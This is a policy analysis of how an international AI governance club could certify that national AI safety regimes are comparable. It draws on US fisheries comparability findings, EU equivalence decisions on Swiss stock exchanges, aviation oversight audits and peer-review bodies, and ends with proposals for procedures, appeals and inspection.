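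Developers from states that required little more than the minimum would face frequent audits and short-lived certificates. Those from strict states could have fewer audits, as long as the club kept checking the regulator's work. If an audit found a fault that the developer's regulator should have caught, the club would need to examine that regulator and the country's other developers before renewing any of their certificates.

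## Who decides whether a regime is comparable

Whether a club certifies countries or developers, someone must weigh the evidence and issue the finding. In other fields, this job has gone to the importing state, a standing international body, or groups of states that review one another.

### American findings on foreign fisheries

The most ambitious recent attempt by an importing state to judge comparability is a US scheme to protect whales, dolphins and other marine mammals, which often die in fishing gear. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972, the US government must ban imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure these animals "in excess of United States standards". It must also insist on "reasonable proof" from the exporting country's government. The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the Commerce Department, examines the proof and issues "comparability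 findings".

According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), a foreign country's programme must be "comparable in effectiveness", meaning that it must achieve comparable results but does not have to copy American rules. The WTO's appeals body accepted the same phrase in the shrimp dispute. For every fishery, the country has to ban the deliberate killing of marine mammals or reliably certify that its exports don't involve it. If a fishery has more than a remote chance of catching the animals by accident, the country also needs a comparable programme to limit accidental deaths. The Service puts fisheries it knows too little about in this riskier group, so a government gains nothing by failing to collect data.

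Applicants had to submit population estimates, annual deaths, monitoring methods and copies of their laws. The Service then focused on the most dangerous cases, such as gillnets used without protective measures near a small or shrinking population.

In September 2025 it announced findings for about 2,500 fisheries in 135 countries and territories. It refused 240 of them, or just under a tenth. Later decisions, listed in NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*, changed the totals slightly:

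| Result | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All fisheries approved | 89 | 93 |
| Some fisheries refused | 34 | 32 |
| All fisheries refused | 12 | 10 |

Four of the 12 in the last row had never applied. The improvement came from New Caledonia, Grenada, Ireland and Suriname, which reapplied and succeeded. The first three had fixed the problems behind their refusals within about six months, according to the Federal Register (2026).

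The government applies, but each finding covers a single fishery, so China lost access for some of its fisheries and kept it for others. An AI club could likewise take applications from governments and issue a separate finding for each developer.

The eight applicants refused outright were mostly small suppliers. Together they accounted for roughly 0.05 percent of the value of imports, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group that considers the findings too lenient. Russia was among the eight, but the United States had already banned its seafood under sanctions. The Service has therefore not yet shown that it would shut out a major supplier entirely. This pattern doesn't prove favouritism, since big exporters can also better afford to monitor their fleets.

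### Delays and lawsuits

More than half a century passed between the law and the first full set of bans. The US Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026) recounts that the Service began work on detailed import rules in 2010, after a petition, and finished them in 2016, after settling a lawsuit. The rules gave exporters a "one-time only" exemption of five years, which the Service then extended by four. Campaign groups sued again in 2024 and won a settlement with fixed deadlines, and the bans began on 1 January 2026. The Service says foreign governments needed time to collect data and build their programmes. That is a reasonable explanation for five years, but it is hard to believe the exemption would have ended without the second lawsuit.

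American importers sued in October 2025 after the Service refused swimming-crab fisheries in Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They argued that American waters could never supply enough crab to replace the lost imports, according to SeafoodSource's *US court dismisses NGO lawsuit opposing swimming crab imports*. Within three weeks of the suit, the government agreed to suspend the ban and reconsider.

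In May 2026 NOAA Fisheries approved three of the four countries and refused the Philippines. It said the three had improved their monitoring and done more to prevent accidental catches, while the Philippines still had no adequate system for reporting deaths and injuries. Eight months is quick for real changes at sea, so better paperwork may explain part of the improvement. But the agency distinguished between the countries on a relevant ground, which it would not have done if it had simply given in to the importers.

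Campaigners are challenging the approvals in a lawsuit filed in May over 44 fisheries in eight countries, including India, Norway and the United Kingdom, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Filed to Halt Seafood Imports from Foreign Fisheries Killing Marine Mammals*.

The longest dispute concerns New Zealand's Māui dolphin. According to an earlier opinion of the US Court of International Trade, the Service rejected a petition in 2019 to ban fish from the dolphin's habitat. The court ordered a ban in 2022, which lasted 17 months, until the Service issued new findings in New Zealand's favour. The court held those findings unlawful in 2025, but they expired and the Service replaced them, so the campaigners had to start again. In July 2026, the court refused to order another ban while the new case continues (Choe-Groves 2026, *Hector's Dolphin Defenders NZ Inc. v. National Marine Fisheries Service*).

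The judge's opinion shows how hard it is to apply "comparable in effectiveness." American rules aim to keep accidental deaths below a tenth of the number a population could lose and still recover or stay healthy. New Zealand has no equivalent number in law, but it has a policy plan, not binding by statute, that aims to keep the Māui dolphin population at 95 percent or more of the level it would reach without human impact. The Service accepted the plan as comparable, partly because New Zealand's model estimated accidental deaths at 0.056 Māui dolphins a year, or about one every 18 years.

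The campaigners replied that a non-binding goal is not a requirement, and that the estimates of deaths relied on old data. Choe-Groves accepted that New Zealand's goals differ on their face from a mandatory rule, but found the Service's reasoning rational enough at this early stage. American courts generally ask whether an agency reasoned sensibly, and let the agency decide which scientists are right. An AI club should expect the same arguments about a country that has ambitious policy goals, few binding duties and a good safety record based on its own figures.

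The ban may have achieved little. A New Zealand official testified that the government changed none of its fishing measures on the relevant coast during those 17 months. The United States buys only about 8 percent of New Zealand's wild finfish exports, and a previous review of the dolphin rules took about two and a half years. The campaigners argue that New Zealand waited because it expected new American findings to end the ban. Both explanations are plausible. A club's refusals will likewise change a country's laws only if access is valuable and the refusal is likely to last.

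### Switzerland's stock exchanges

In the fisheries cases, the parties argued about protecting dolphins, which was the aim of the rules. The EU's treatment of Swiss stock exchanges had much less to do with the quality of Swiss regulation.

EU law required investment firms to trade most shares either within the EU or on a foreign exchange that the European Commission had declared equivalent. To qualify, the foreign country had to authorize and effectively supervise its exchanges, have clear rules for admitting shares to trading, make companies disclose information to investors, and prevent insider dealing and market manipulation.

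The European Commission found that Switzerland met all four (*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441*, 2017). But its decision was valid for only one year, while its decisions on the United States, Hong Kong and Australia had no time limit, according to Mondaq. Any extension would depend in particular on progress towards an "institutional" agreement about Switzerland's overall participation in the EU's single market.

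The European Commission (2017) defended its different treatment of Switzerland on two grounds. Every share in Switzerland's top-20 index also traded in the EU, so trading in Switzerland had a larger effect on European markets. Switzerland also had much closer commercial ties with the EU than the other countries did, which the Commission said required a special framework. The larger effect could justify more frequent checks on Swiss supervision, but the closer ties don't affect whether Switzerland can catch an insider dealer.

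A year later, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) repeated the finding that Switzerland met all four conditions, but extended recognition by only six months. In June 2019 the European Commission judged progress on the institutional agreement "insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Commission refuses to extend equivalence for Swiss stock exchange at present*. Recognition lapsed at the end of that month, although the Commission had found nothing wrong with Swiss supervision.

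Switzerland retaliated by barring EU platforms from trading the shares of Swiss-listed companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Brexit*. The ban also protected Swiss exchanges. The EU rule applied to Swiss shares only because they traded so often in the EU, so once that trading stopped, European firms could go back to trading them in Switzerland. The Brussels think tank Bruegel says European participation in the Swiss exchanges could have collapsed without a countermeasure.

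The standoff lasted almost six years. Mondaq's *Switzerland again allows dual listings in the EU* explains that the EU eventually narrowed its trading rule. Switzerland lifted its countermeasure in May 2025, and the Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance said that Switzerland would continue to seek recognition.

An AI club that behaved like this would weaken the main incentive it offers, because a government will spend less on AI oversight if it expects the club to refuse it anyway over fishing quotas or a trade dispute. Some applicants could also retaliate far more painfully than Switzerland did, for example by withholding chips or critical minerals.

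### Two judges of the same aviation regulators

Aviation has both a standing international body and a powerful national judge. ICAO and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assess foreign regulators against the same international standards, but in different ways:

| | ICAO | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | All 193 members | Those whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or sell tickets jointly with American airlines |
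| Method | Hundreds of standard questions on law, staffing, licensing, inspection and enforcement | A narrower assessment by the FAA's own staff |
| What it publishes | Scores by subject, and warnings of "significant safety concerns" | Category 1 (meets the standards) or Category 2 (does not), without detailed findings |
| Consequence | None automatically, though other states may act on the results | Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot add American routes; existing flights continue under closer inspection |

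ICAO and the FAA differed on Thailand's aviation oversight for more than seven years. ICAO issued a warning about the country's certification of airlines in June 2015, and the FAA put it in Category 2 that December. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

ICAO and the FAA were assessing different things, though. An ICAO warning signals a serious, immediate problem, which Thailand had fixed by recertifying its airlines. The FAA's rating reflects whether the regulator meets minimum standards more generally. Thai Airways had also dropped its last American route in 2015, so Thailand probably had less reason to hurry to satisfy the FAA. A club that relied on another body's rating would need to know exactly what the rating measured.

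When Russia misused foreign-owned aircraft in 2022, the EU and the FAA acted in April, while ICAO didn't issue its warning until June. Two months is a long delay if the danger is an AI model that anyone can download. But Russia could easily dismiss the Western decisions as sanctions, and that was harder to do with ICAO's warning because Russia was a member.

ICAO's member states also had decades to agree on technical standards, since they signed its founding convention in 1944 and mandatory audits began only in 1999. An AI inspectorate founded next year would have to write its standards and inspect countries against them at the same time.

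### How states review one another

In a peer review, governments judge each other. The UN's Universal Periodic Review covers every member state's human rights record. Three states drawn by lot help run each review. The country under review can ask for one of the three to come from its own region, and can reject one of the three. Any UN member may then make recommendations, and the country decides whether to "support" or merely "note" each one. It can therefore encourage friendly governments to speak, support their mild suggestions, and note the harsh ones from its rivals.

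*The Relational Politics of Shaming* (Terman and Voeten, 2018) found that states in this process were more lenient towards their strategic partners than towards other countries. But when a partner did criticize, the country under review was more likely to accept the recommendation. An AI club of allies should expect both effects.

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery uses a tougher procedure, in which two member states lead the examination of a third. They question its prosecutors and hear from companies and outside critics. The examined country can dispute the draft report but cannot block its adoption, which requires only the agreement of all the other members.

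In 2006 Britain dropped a bribery investigation into BAE Systems' arms deals with Saudi Arabia. The OECD Working Group on Bribery publicly criticized British law in 2008 and warned that foreign business partners might need to check British companies more carefully. Parliament passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. British campaigners and law reformers had also been asking for one, so the group deserves only some of the credit.

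Peer review would not work well for AI because too few countries have qualified reviewers. Dozens of countries have prosecutors who can judge a bribery case, but few have officials who can judge the testing of a frontier model. Companies from those few countries often compete with the developer under review. Reviewers would also soon have to face the states they had judged, which encourages mutual leniency. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively weak in evaluation and verification, so most reviewers would be learning on the job.

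### Strengths of the three kinds of judge

| | Importing state | Standing body | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | High, if it pays for staff | High, once it has standards and regular work | Depends on which states review |
| Access to secrets | Good with allies, poor with rivals | Better with rivals, if they trust its staff | Poor when the reviewers are competitors |
| Independence | Low | Moderate, since its members pay for it | Low among friends and among enemies |
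| Speed | Fast when it wants to be | Slow | Slow, and often on a fixed cycle |
| Power to enforce | High | Low | Low, apart from embarrassment |

The importing state's main advantage is that it controls its own border. Its main weakness is that its motives can sway its decision, and they also determine how quickly it acts. American officials acted against Russia's aviation regulator within weeks but took decades to act on dolphins. A standing body is less likely to be swayed by one country's importers or diplomats, but it relies on others to enforce its findings.

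### AI bodies that could do the job

No existing AI body has a mandate to decide whether a country's safety regime is good enough for access to other countries' markets.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the most relevant expertise, since its members have already tested models together. But the network's job is to improve measurement methods. It cannot demand a model from a developer, inspect a foreign regulator or issue a binding finding. China is not a member, so it would have little reason to give the network access to its files.

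Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. China had proposed the organization a year earlier and offered to host it in Shanghai. The aims it gave then were to cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and coordinate governance, but not to inspect or certify. The signatories could add those functions later, but an American-led club would probably put little trust in the results, just as Beijing would put little trust in a report from Washington.

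In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a forum for governments and others to exchange views. Neither can inspect a country, and both deal only with non-military AI. The panel could still help a club by reporting which tests of dangerous capabilities have good scientific support.

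National agencies have more power, but it is divided among them. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but can't exclude them from the market. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the AI Act gives it no procedure for recognizing a foreign regime. The US Commerce Department can stop exports, but that power alone doesn't let it certify imports. American state agencies can designate federal rules as equivalent, but not foreign ones.

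A new body would therefore need a new mandate. Trager and colleagues recommend that the board of their proposed International AI Organization include states with and without frontier developers, technical experts and civil society, so that no government can easily use it for unrelated political ends. They also suggest that a small group of states might start first, which seems the most realistic route. A club could hire a permanent staff, borrow testers from the network's members, and leave decisions on access to its member governments.

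### Procedures any judge needs

A club should publish its criteria before anyone applies and judge applicants only by those criteria. The EU published its four conditions for stock exchanges, but then made renewal depend on a fifth, unrelated condition. Test questions can stay secret, as long as applicants know which dangers the tests cover and what counts as a pass.

The burden of proof should fall on the applicant, since it controls most of the evidence. The fisheries rules work this way, and countries that never applied lost access for all their listed fisheries. But the applicant's own figures should not be enough. The Service can use information from other sources, and an AI club should use its own model tests, whistleblower reports and interviews with developers' former staff. If a country won't let inspectors see any release files, the club should treat its claims about those files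 as unproven.

Provisional access gives a country time to fix a known gap. The fisheries exemption shows the risk, because the Service could keep it in place just by extending it. Provisional access should end automatically on a fixed date, with at most one extension, unless the club has issued a full finding. It should also cover only closed models that the club can cut off from its users.

Findings need review dates too. Fisheries findings last four years, with a progress report after two, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions* and NOAA Fisheries (2025). A four-year AI finding issued when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have expired only last week. A one-year term would be safer for findings about a regime, and certificates for individual models should expire sooner than that.

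Short terms carry a risk, as Switzerland discovered, because every renewal is another opportunity to demand something unrelated. The club can reduce this risk by giving every country the same term and applying the original criteria at renewal. It could also let a finding continue for a few months if the club's review is late.

The grounds for withdrawal should be as specific as those for admission. They might include a law that weakens the regulator, a refusal to admit inspectors, a false statement in the application, or a serious incident that the regulator failed to investigate. An accident alone should not be enough, because that would punish countries for reporting accidents. The club also needs a faster way to suspend access for a few weeks while it investigates.

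Finally, a club needs someone to hear appeals. The crab importers obtained a second review for countries that would otherwise have lost access, and campaigners exposed approvals that a court found unlawful. A club should therefore hear from people whom an approval might harm, as well as from rejected applicants. Much of the evidence will be too sensitive for an open court, so the appeals panel would need members with security clearance and technical training.

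An appeal must also take less time than a finding lasts. If an appeal takes 18 months and a finding lasts 12, every finding will expire before anybody can overturn it. The New Zealand campaigners won against one set of findings and then had to challenge its replacement. A panel should be able to rule on an expired finding if the new one repeats its reasoning.

### Separating the facts from the decision on access

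One body could establish the facts while another decides who gets access. Inspectors would examine the regulator's release files and report whether the country met each published criterion. Governments would then vote on access.

The main advantage is that outsiders could see which part of a decision was political. In the Swiss case they could see this only because the Commission put its technical conclusion and its political condition in the same document. A government that expected embarrassment might have written a less favourable technical assessment instead. Inspectors who don't negotiate trade agreements have less reason to do this. The Doing Business scandal supports this, since the World Bank had other dealings with the countries it ranked. The inspectors would need a budget fixed for several years and a director whom no single member could dismiss.

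Even if inspection were separate from the vote, governments would lobby the inspectors, just as they lobbied the World Bank, because the inspectors' report would affect the result. Many of the findings would also require judgment. Inspectors can establish that a regulator spent three weeks testing a model, but reasonable people may disagree about whether three weeks was enough. Publishing inspectors' dissenting opinions would at least show how close the judgment was.

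The obvious objection is that states will not accept this. Access to advanced AI affects military power and alliances, and no American president is likely to let foreign inspectors decide whether Chinese models may enter the country. Governments may dislike even an advisory report, because a favourable report on a rival would make refusing it access look political.

But states have accepted something similar in aviation for decades. ICAO audits the regulators, and the United States and the EU make their own decisions about access. An AI club could likewise let its members refuse a country that had passed, as long as they gave their reasons publicly. Some members would give vague reasons such as "national security", but applicants would at least know that they had not been refused because of their oversight.

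The more important limit is on admitting allies. Refusing a country with good oversight loses the club trade and goodwill, but admitting an ally with poor oversight exposes every member to that ally's models, and governments will be tempted to do it anyway. The club could therefore let a simple majority refuse a country that the inspectors had passed, but require near-unanimity to admit one that they had failed.
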